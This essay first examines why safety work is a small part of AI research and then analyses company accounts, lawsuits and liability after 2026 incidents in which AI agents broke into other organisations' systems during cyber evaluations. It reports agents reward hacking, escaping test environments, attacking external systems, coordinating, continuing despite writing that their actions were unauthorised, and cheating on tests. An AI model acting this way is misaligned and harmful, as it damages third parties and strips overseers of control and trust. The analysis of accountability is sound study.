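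Safety articles are cited more on average than AI articles as a whole, which is evidence that safety research earns recognition. ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. Among articles with an American author, the latest averages are 48 for safety and 34 for AI overall. A young researcher who wants her work to be read has no obvious reason to avoid the subject.

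However, a few famous papers can raise an average substantially, and some of them also improved capability. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list OpenAI's work on training language models with human feedback among the most cited examples in their review. A specialist in a topic with no commercial use may not get that recognition.

### What students hear about careers

Doctoral students usually work on what their supervisor knows and has money for, so departments without safety researchers tend not to produce any. Advice about entering safety research has therefore come largely from outside universities.

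Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the community that gives this advice. That community grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in what people do now. They describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI) and follows discussions on web forums. She decides to devote her career to reducing risks from AI. She then takes a job at a technology company, where she builds large language models and, in her spare time, reads papers on making them safer.

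The student is fictional, but her story raises a problem for the view that safety is a specialism. She has accepted a duty to prevent harm, yet she is paid to make models and reads about safety as a hobby. She would not need to study models' unexpected behaviour in the evenings if her employer regarded it as part of her job.

Fellowships are another way into safety research. MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors, led 48 of the safety papers at the three conferences, the most of any organisation on a list of known safety groups. Mila, a research institute in Montreal, led 46. Such programmes can train newcomers in months, but university departments may then have no posts for them.

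People already in the field face obstacles too. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 about studies that involve human participants. Respondents generally valued such studies but lacked time, funding and access to participants. Many also described tension with mentors or institutions. Technical researchers valued research on people less and collaborated less with other disciplines.

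Some research on unexpected behaviour requires studying people as well as models. For example, testing a model alone cannot show whether a programmer would notice that it had altered her tests. A technical researcher who wanted to find out would need participants, a budget and perhaps a psychologist, and could produce a benchmark more quickly.

Bo and colleagues recruited participants mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, and everyone they surveyed already worked on the subject. Their results help explain why safety research takes the form it does, but not why most AI researchers work on something else.

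### Access to large models

Less than ten years ago, an academic could train a language model on a handful of graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing in AI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* uses this example to show how far universities have fallen behind. Today's most capable models cost far more to train than a university laboratory can afford, so academics have to study companies' models.

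What outside researchers can learn depends on what kind of access they have. Anyone can pay to send a commercial model questions and record its answers, which is enough to catch it cheating on an impossible programming task. But the training records revealed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit, and outsiders could not read those. They also can't easily see how a model behaves with real customers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out that existing monitoring software makes it increasingly feasible to give researchers structured access to such data. Companies would probably also need legal protection before agreeing to this.

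Some academics get round the problem by working with company staff. Google DeepMind employees contributed to 107 of the conference safety papers but led only 42, and OpenAI and Anthropic staff often join or mentor projects based elsewhere. Collaboration gives outsiders knowledge they would otherwise lack, but a company can decline to join a project if it dislikes the likely results.

Lack of access is at most a partial explanation. Interpretability became the largest topic at the conferences, and academics can do much of it on smaller models whose weights anyone can download. A researcher without a partner at a frontier lab still has plenty of useful work to do, even if she can't investigate a particular commercial failure.

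### A field outside the usual departments

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the safety community sustains itself through career advice, web forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, which reinforce one another. Donors who share the community's ideas pay for much of this. A student can learn about AI safety on a forum, win a prize, receive a grant and get a job within the same network.

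This gave alignment research a start that universities had not provided. Departments hire in established subjects, and journals need reviewers who already know the topic, so a new subject can go a long time without jobs or reviewers. Transformer similarly suggests that safety researchers avoided some of academia's faults by building their own institutions, but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

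They risked losing criticism from people with different assumptions. If the same donors support both the forecasters who say a danger is large and the researchers who study it, agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be from independent groups. But every new discipline has had its own meetings, patrons and prizes. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately studied only one community, so their account can't show whether it is more closed than others were at the same age.

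Having a separate field for safety may also encourage other researchers to leave safety to it. A computer vision researcher who associates "AI safety" with web forums and human extinction may not see her own work on unreliable image classifiers as part of it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh believe such associations discourage people from joining the field, but they reviewed papers and did not ask researchers why they had or had not joined.

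The growth since 2019 suggests that the barrier, if it exists, is now lower. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the conferences involved a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did. The specialists published more every year, but by 2026 other researchers were publishing more than they were.

### Why the share is small

A field may publish few safety papers because most people in it consider safety somebody else's job. It may also have few good problems to work on, too little money or too few trained people, or its members may have looked at the risk and reasonably decided that other subjects matter more.

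The timing best fits a shortage of tractable problems. Safety's share of conference papers rose especially fast between 2023 and 2024, soon after capable chatbots became widely available. Work on monitoring, deception and dangerous capabilities started from almost nothing in the same period. Researchers who had told Gates in 2022 that they were waiting for current examples or a more specific question could now find both.

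But money and publicity arrived in those years too. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, finds that funding and research attention seldom move together and that one tends to follow the other by years. If grants usually came first, that would suggest a shortage of money had held research back. If they usually came later, funders were probably responding to interest that already existed.

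Most of the researchers surveyed want safety research to have higher priority, which makes it harder to argue that its current share reflects a considered judgement of the risk. That may still be true of individuals, who can want the field to do more safety research and rightly judge that they are more useful where they are. No one knows what the right share would be, and 2% might be plenty if a few hundred well-equipped people could solve the main problems.

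The recent growth least supports the explanation that a professional norm leaves safety to specialists. If most researchers had firmly held that norm, specialists should have written most of the new papers. But authors can also adopt the word "safety" because it is fashionable, and a language model that reads only titles and abstracts can't easily distinguish new research from a new label. Someone could check this by reclassifying the papers from their methods and results, with the introductions removed.

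Other evidence would separate the remaining explanations. ICLR makes both rejected and accepted papers public, so researchers could compare safety's share of submissions with its share of acceptances. If the two were the same, reviewers would not be the obstacle. Funders could track applicants who narrowly missed or narrowly won a grant. If most of those who missed returned to capability research while those who won stayed in safety, money would be a constraint. A company could offer access to its models by lottery and compare what the winners and losers went on to study.

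The most direct test of the norm would be to ask established researchers with secure jobs how serious they think the risk is, then offer them money, access and a well-defined problem to work on. Some might decline because they think the risk is small, which is a judgement about AI rather than about whose job it is to prevent harm. It would be much better evidence that researchers see prevention as someone else's job if people with the right skills declined even though they thought the risk was serious.

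## How companies explained the agent incidents of 2026

Interviews and surveys record what researchers think about responsibility before anything serious has gone wrong. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, and the companies had to explain why. Between them, they blamed the models, the test conditions, an outside contractor and their own procedures.

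### What happened

The best-documented incidents happened while companies were testing how well a model could break into computers. Companies run these tests to learn what a model can do before they decide how to restrict it. In a typical exercise, known as capture the flag, the model has to find secret information on a practice machine. The companies switched off some of the safeguards that come with their released models and relied on keeping the practice machines separate from the internet.

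The largest incident was the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents in an OpenAI test got onto the internet and looked for the test's answers. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took from 9 to 13 July. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried it out.

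That announcement led Anthropic to search its records. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, and it later found a fourth case from January. Meta confirmed a similar incident on 5 August, and Google confirmed three on 18 September. Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv that tests models for several labs, had built the environments for the Anthropic, Meta and Google tests.

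At least one incident began outside a hacking exercise. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research public spending on healthcare broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and reached three other government systems, according to Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it*. The portal held totals, not individual patients' claims.

### OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach

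OpenAI gave its fullest explanation on 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It attributed the breach partly to the models, whose behaviour it called misaligned. The agents were reward hacking, and they rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

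OpenAI also blamed the conditions of the test. It had not extended the safeguards on its released products to all its internal evaluations, and its monitoring software was not running on this one. OpenAI calculated afterwards that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

The third cause was OpenAI's own response. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the company's technical report showed that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the company had concluded the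 incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

OpenAI therefore accepted a good deal of responsibility, but it did not say whose job it was to pass on the warning. Its remedy suggests this was unclear at the time, since it promised clearer rules on when staff should escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run.

Outsiders could check only part of this account. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events between 7 and 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May. The independent analysis therefore concentrated on what the agents did, and most public information about what the staff knew comes from OpenAI.

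### How Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), put most of the blame on the test set-up. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but the models did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic considered this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. Anthropic thought both companies could have caught the mistake, but said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

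This explanation relied on the models' written reasoning, which often described the real internet as part of a simulation. Anthropic's researchers then tested whether the models had continued because they believed this. They restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the record of its incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model wrote more about possible harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed single pieces of evidence to separate copies of the model without the earlier context, those copies were much more likely to conclude that a system was real.

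In September, Anthropic withdrew part of its first account, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written. It now saw two forms of misalignment in the incidents: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. In a test based on the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

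The change affects who is responsible. If the open connection had been the whole cause, the people who configured the test would be mainly responsible. If the model would also attack systems despite strong evidence that they were real, the people who trained it share that responsibility.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests how training could produce such a model. Anthropic trained a model on 80 sets of tasks whose rewards it knew models could obtain by cheating. In simulations, the model then tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it misbehaved more than it had before this training. Anthropic suspected that flawed tasks in its ordinary training had contributed to the real incidents. However, its later investigation found no single root cause, and biased reasoning did not become more common during training,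 so nobody has established the connection.

Anthropic also described problems with its own procedures. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and some reviewers dismissed warnings about flawed ones as false alarms. In April it froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of the environments. It had also begun moving product engineers to security work that spring, before it knew of any break-in. Anthropic said it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those in other companies' environments.

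### Meta, Google and the contractor

In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", its partner, for giving the model internet access. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

Irregular's mistake explains how the model reached the internet but not what it did there. Meta acknowledged that the model had exploited a security weakness in another company's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular told NPR that the incident was of the same nature as Anthropic's (WUWM, 2026). If that is right, Anthropic's later findings give Meta a reason to examine how it trained the model as well as how Irregular ran the test. A letter about the incident, published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), calls such misconfigurations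 "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

Google said nothing publicly about its three May incidents until The Wall Street Journal reported them, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, as saying that "the model stopped" in every case. Google said it had not disclosed the incidents because the model's stopping meant its safety measures had worked. It also denied that the model had acted against its training, as ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reported.

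By the time the model stopped, however, it had already used guessed or discovered passwords to enter all three companies. Three cases are also too few to show that it stops reliably. If a model stops with probability *q* each time, the chance that it stops in three independent cases is

*q*<sup>3</sup>.

A model that stopped only 37% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of stopping three times in a row. One of Anthropic's models also stopped when it identified a target as real, which Anthropic initially found encouraging. But when researchers reran the model from earlier points in the record, it continued the attack most of the time.

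A lab that hires a contractor keeps some of the responsibility. Irregular knew the most about how its environments connected to the internet, but the labs chose Irregular, allowed their models to run with fewer safeguards and knew the most about what those models could do. American law usually does not hold a company liable for an independent contractor's negligence, though courts make exceptions for especially dangerous work. It is unclear whether testing a model's hacking ability qualifies.

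| Account | Cause named | What the company changed or paused |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on Hugging Face, 26 August | The model, missing safeguards in the test, and the company's slow response | Isolated the main model, paused some training, required monitoring |
| Anthropic, 30 July | The test set-up and a misunderstanding with its partner | Stopped its cyber evaluations |
| Anthropic, 31 August and September | Its own operational security and the models' misalignment | Paused higher-risk training, set conditions for outside testers |
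| Meta, 5 August | A partner's mistake | Began an investigation |
| Google, 18 September | A partner's test, with no fault in the model | Worked with the partner on changes to its testing |

### The pauses and the new rules

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as Nolan (2026) reported, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, then resumed most of it with a new monitor. In late September OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Live Science that the model had not met the company's standard for staying within its task and authorisation.

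These pauses took time and money, so they are better evidence of concern than a statement would be. They also show that managers had control over training, which is a condition for blaming them. A company that can stop training after an accident could have stopped it beforehand, if it had known it needed to.

Some of the new rules assign specific duties to specific people. The engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed mostly had no such duties. Anthropic now asks outside testers of models with reduced safeguards to verify before every evaluation that the environment is closed. They must also confirm that each task has a solution and tell the model what is out of bounds. The prompt should tell the model not to use the internet, because earlier prompts had only said, wrongly, that the internet was unavailable.

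OpenAI set a rule that, after one of the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Less than a month later, on 20 September, an agent got out of its environment during a training run. California alleges that the run continued for two hours after OpenAI detected the escape. If that is true and the alert was severe enough for the rule to apply, OpenAI missed its own deadline. American courts can treat such a lapse as evidence of carelessness, though not as proof.

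### Telling the people affected

Companies are also responsible for how quickly they tell the victims. The Australian government criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to report the Medicare breach, which also became the subject of a parliamentary inquiry. OpenAI would deserve much more blame if it knew in June and stayed silent until September than if it discovered the breach in September and reported it at once.

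Anthropic was quick by the second measure. It began its review on 23 July, identified three incidents by the next day and sent notices on 27 July. But the earliest incident dated from April, so the affected organisation learned of it about three months after it happened. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the incidents themselves.

Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, pointed out in an alert to its clients that OpenAI and Anthropic each held the main evidence of what their agents had done, but examined it only after an outside event prompted them to. A duty to report promptly after discovery therefore achieves little on its own, because a company that doesn't read its records won't discover the incidents in them.

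### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Journalists and officials often call these agents "rogue". Critics object that the word shifts blame from people to software, because an employer can disown a rogue employee. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, similarly spoke of the Medicare agent as one might speak of a pushy official, saying it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

Loris Degioanni, the founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that an agent's autonomy always starts with tasks, tools and access that people provide. In his view, much of what looks like independence is an agent filling gaps in its instructions. If so, the person who wrote the instructions, or gave the agent more access than it needed, bears some responsibility for what it does.

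Defenders of the word reply that nobody told the agents to do these things. OpenAI described the conduct at Hugging Face as "dangerous actions that no human directed", which is true as far as anyone knows. An engineer who orders a break-in does a different wrong from one who fails to prevent it, so investigators need a term for behaviour that nobody requested. Degioanni's explanation also fits some cases badly. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, and then continued. Others gave the same reason for refusing to take part. A gap in the instructions doesn't explain why some continued and others refused, and the people who trained the models would have to find out what does.

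People who call an agent "rogue" do not always excuse the company. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports a lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of failing to rein in hundreds of rogue agents. Similarly, newspapers called Nick Leeson a "rogue trader" after his secret losses brought down Barings Bank in 1995, but the official inquiry still criticised the bank's managers for failing to supervise him. Leeson also went to prison, which an agent can't do, so nobody bears the blame that people assign to an agent. Britain's AI Security Institute calls such actions "unsanctioned", which means that nobody approved them, without suggesting that the software's owner is no longer responsible for it.

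Many commentators on the incidents have a commercial interest in the advice they give. Sysdig sells security monitoring, and Degioanni recommends watching agents in real time. Lowenstein Sandler's alert lists questions about contracts and records that clients may pay a lawyer to answer. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, said that companies would solve AI safety in the open. Their advice may still be good, and both OpenAI and Anthropic expanded their monitoring. The labs have the most at stake, because anything they say about the cause could become evidence against them.

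### How negligence law applies to the Hugging Face breach

Aaron Rieke, a consultant and former Federal Trade Commission official, told a panel in Washington on 13 October: "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that a negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal connection between the failure and the injury. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence over the July breach, it would generally have to show all four.

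California law starts from the rule that everyone must take reasonable care not to injure others, even without a contract between them. A company that practises breaking into computers can expect that a mistake might affect somebody else's computers. Hugging Face would probably succeed in showing that it was owed a duty of care.

*Failure to take precautions.* In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that leaving out a precaution is careless when its burden is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Precautions seldom remove a risk entirely, so it is more accurate to count only the reduction in probability:

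*B* < (*P*<sub>0</sub> − *P*<sub>1</sub>)*L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P*<sub>0</sub> and *P*<sub>1</sub> are the probabilities of harm without it and with it, and *L* is the loss. If a break-in would do $10 million of damage and monitoring would reduce its probability from 10% to 2%, a company should be willing to spend up to $800,000 on monitoring.

Those figures are invented, but *B* was probably low. OpenAI already used monitoring software on much of its other work. It ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure what its models could do, but an alert to the security team would not have spoiled the measurement. The warning signs in May make the failure look worse. In its defence, OpenAI could say that it had tested the environment, that the agents had found weaknesses nobody knew about, and that the industry had no agreed standard for such tests.

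Injury is probably the weakest part of the negligence claim. The agents obtained credentials and some private data, and Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems. It found no tampering with its public models. Many American courts refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, so Hugging Face would need to show damage to its property or find an exception.

To prove causation, Hugging Face would have to show that reasonable care would have prevented the breach. OpenAI's own estimate of more than a day's warning helps Hugging Face, because that should have been enough time to stop the test. OpenAI could reply that the agents also exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. In California, that would probably reduce the damages in proportion to Hugging Face's share of the fault but not defeat the claim.

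Much of the evidence for a legal claim by Hugging Face against OpenAI comes from OpenAI's own report. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing it, but the risk of such claims gives other companies a reason to disclose less. If Hugging Face won, OpenAI would normally pay the damages for its employees' mistakes, so a court might never need to decide which employees were careless.

### Product liability, criminal intent and open models

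Under product liability, an injured person can sue the maker of a defective product, often without proving carelessness. The defect may be in the design or in the lack of an adequate warning. Keith notes that a court would first have to accept that an AI system is a product. A product liability claim fits a model on sale, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, better than it fits the Hugging Face breach, because the model mainly involved in the breach was for OpenAI's internal use and was never sold.

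Criminal cases are harder because most crimes require a particular state of mind. Anti-hacking laws generally apply to someone who knowingly enters a system without permission. The agents did enter a system, but the law doesn't treat software as a person, and what an agent writes in its reasoning doesn't count as an employee's knowledge. Delangue said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, although Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

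Some offences require only recklessness, which usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. To prove that, a prosecutor would have to show who at OpenAI knew what. One team had seen the unauthorised activity in May, but OpenAI says the leaders handling the July problem did not understand its importance. Some American courts have allowed prosecutors to combine what different employees knew and attribute the total to the company, but others have rejected this.

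Open models, which anyone can download and alter, add more parties who might be responsible. Suppose one company publishes a model, a second retrains it to be more persistent, and a third runs it as an agent that breaks into a hospital's computer systems. The publisher cannot switch the model off or see how others use it. The second company may have caused the fault but never dealt with the customer. If the third deliberately removed the safeguards, the case looks more like misuse. The hospital would have to trace the behaviour to one of these changes, and nobody has a reliable way to do that for trained models. This may become a practical problem, since OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon.

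The Washington panel also discussed compulsory insurance, modelled on an American law for nuclear power. It would compensate victims even when nobody could establish fault, but insurers would find it hard to set premiums for a technology that changes quickly and in which several companies may have the same weakness. The incidents illustrate this difficulty, since problems in one contractor's tests affected three labs.

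### Whether the behaviour was foreseeable

OpenAI called the breach "unprecedented" when it announced its role in July, but that does not mean it was unforeseeable. OpenAI was testing whether its models could break into computers, the tests included tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and researchers had known about reward hacking for years. OpenAI illustrated its account with the boat-racing program that Gates had described to researchers in 2022.

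Courts usually ask whether a person could foresee the general kind of harm, not every detail. In a 1963 British case, workmen left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it, and a boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him. The House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. By the same reasoning, OpenAI may have been able to foresee a break-in even if it did not foresee the route its agents took. It has a better excuse for not expecting hundreds of agents to cooperate, because that behavior was much newer.

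Hindsight makes accidents look more predictable than they were, so what people knew at the time matters most. The incidents at Anthropic and Google between January and May happened before any lab had disclosed a similar case. Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same behaviour in its models, but it could reasonably say that it had underestimated how serious the consequences could be. OpenAI's position in July was harder to defend, because one of its own teams had seen agents reach the internet in May.

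After 21 July, surprise was a poor excuse for any lab. Lowenstein Sandler wrote after Anthropic's announcement that two disclosures did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". Traditional common law similarly made a dog's owner liable for a bite if he already knew the dog was dangerous, so owners often escaped liability for a first bite. A bite by a neighbour's dog would not have counted against him. But labs train their models by similar methods, so an incident at one lab is much better evidence about another lab's models than one dog's bite is about another dog.

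By September companies also had incident rates to plan with. Anthropic's first search found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 100,000 more runs in similar conditions would produce about four more affected runs. Britain's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, about 8%. The two rates are not comparable because the conditions differed, but either would give a manager reason to expect further incidents. Matthias's responsibility gap applies only to harm that nobody could have foreseen or controlled, and incidents after July 2026 are difficult to place in that category.

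### Lawsuits and the search for someone to hold responsible

The first lawsuit came on 29 September, when Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a non-profit group whose computers the agents had never entered, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's argument that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The group wants a court to bar those agents from other people's systems without permission and to make OpenAI change how it develops AI. An OpenAI spokesperson called the suit "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

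LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law and disabled safeguards without carefully supervising the agents, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. Hugging Face is not a party, so LASST must show that it was harmed itself. It says it had to divert staff and money to explain the incident to regulators and the public. In 2023, California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had diverted resources to oppose an insurer's policy.

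On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and competing unfairly, according to IBTimes UK. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told investigators of more than 80. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks.

Bonta is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. If a court instead counted every recorded action at Hugging Face as a violation, the maximum would be $44 million. An order to change how OpenAI runs its tests could matter more to the company than either sum. In *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*, McCabe writes that liability is clear in some cases but that courts have not fully tested how existing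 laws apply to AI.

Both suits are against organisations, not researchers. When YouGov polled the British public, respondents also placed responsibility on the company ahead of its researchers and engineers. In their main public explanations, OpenAI and Anthropic do not name any employee as responsible either.

Anthropic says it follows a "blameless postmortem culture", in which investigators look for causes without punishing the people involved. Supporters of this practice argue that employees who fear punishment hide mistakes. American aviation works partly this way. Pilots who report their own unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. If applied too widely, the practice could let everyone assume that someone else was responsible.

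An investigator can avoid this by asking what people's duties were instead of who was to blame. In a letter to Anthropic on 2 September, the congressman Greg Casar complained that the company had not fully answered his earlier questions. He asked whether anyone had collected the network logs from the test environments, and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them" (Casar, 2026). Anthropic could answer without blaming an employee by saying whether reading those logs had been part of anyone's job.

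## Lab employees who call for a slower pace

Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic worried more about what the companies would build next than about the incidents the companies had already explained. These employees accepted that their own work could contribute to a disaster. Unlike the neuroscientist whom Gates interviewed in 2022, they could not say that their field had little to do with the problem. Most of them kept working and asked for a way to slow every company at once, while a few resigned.

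### Researchers on the automation of their own work

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about handing AI research over to AI systems (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest worked at other companies or non-profit organisations. Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

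In 18 of the interviews, researchers said automation would amplify the other risks of AI by speeding up progress in every capability. In 17, they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. The pace matters for unexpected behaviour because fixing it takes time. Anthropic had about three months to work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating before it released the next models. If new models arrived every few weeks, a developer might train the next one before anyone understood the fault in the last.

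The figure of 20 out of 25 is not an estimate for the whole profession. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part. They found seven of the participants by searching for papers on subjects such as self-improving AI, eight through related conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme. They looked for people who disagreed, but people who have written about a danger are more likely than most to take it seriously.

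Every interviewee at a frontier lab described regular discussions at work about AI that improves itself, and said their leaders encouraged these discussions. The academics interviewed were more sceptical, and some had hardly considered the idea. One doctoral student said people who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Lab researchers attributed the difference to experience, because they had seen predictions about the limits of AI repeatedly turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that labs depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. Believers also tend to leave universities for the labs, which would produce a divide even if nobody changed their mind. Whatever the cause, the people with the most control over these systems also discussed the danger most, so they would struggle to claim later that it surprised them.

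When discussing who should act, the researchers mostly talked about governments and companies. They were divided over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crossed them. One lab researcher thought it would be "a nightmare" to verify that companies were complying. Another participant pointed out that a limit precise enough to enforce, such as a test score, may have little to do with the danger. Almost all favoured some form of transparency, such as compulsory reports on how much research a company has automated.

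Transparency matters here because a company can use a model for research without selling it. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. If labs do keep these models to themselves, their employees may be the only people who know what the models do.

### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued in an open letter known as "Right to Warn" that without effective government oversight of AI companies, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", The Hill reported. But they said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies.

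The thirteen signers asked the companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also wanted protection from retaliation, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Six signed anonymously, which suggests they feared retaliation.

The letter was about speech and did not ask anyone to slow down, but any duty to warn depends on being free to speak. An engineer who sees an agent break out of a test knows something outsiders don't, but if her contract forbids her to disclose it, she can only tell a manager who may not want to delay a launch. It would be unfair to blame her for the public's ignorance without also blaming the employer who wrote the contract.

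### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a much larger statement called "Pacing the Frontier". akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the public list made that day, lists 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter were anonymous. Willison later gave the total as 1,324.

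*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the three-paragraph statement in full. The signatories write that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They say society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

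The signatories ask only that the US government back international work on the technology and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they do not call for a stop or a pause. They also ask nothing of their employers and make no commitments themselves, so a researcher could sign the statement and continue making training runs faster. One signatory at OpenAI, Geoff Penington, acknowledged the tension when he wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wished they were harder.

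People can sincerely want a rule while continuing without one. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1973 that ice hockey players who went without helmets often said they would welcome a rule requiring everyone to wear one. A player who wore one alone gave up a little speed and vision to his opponents, but under a rule nobody lost any advantage. Many signatories gave the same reason in comments attached to their names. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does".

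The reason is stronger for some signatories than for others. A network engineer at Meta cannot set the pace of her company's research, so appealing to the government may be the most she can do short of leaving. But the signatories also included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of the base models behind Claude; and Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who run research at OpenAI. These four have real control over what their companies train, and both companies interrupted some of their training that summer.

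Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed the statement by the first evening. He thought senior people had signed at a much higher rate. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or not seen the statement.

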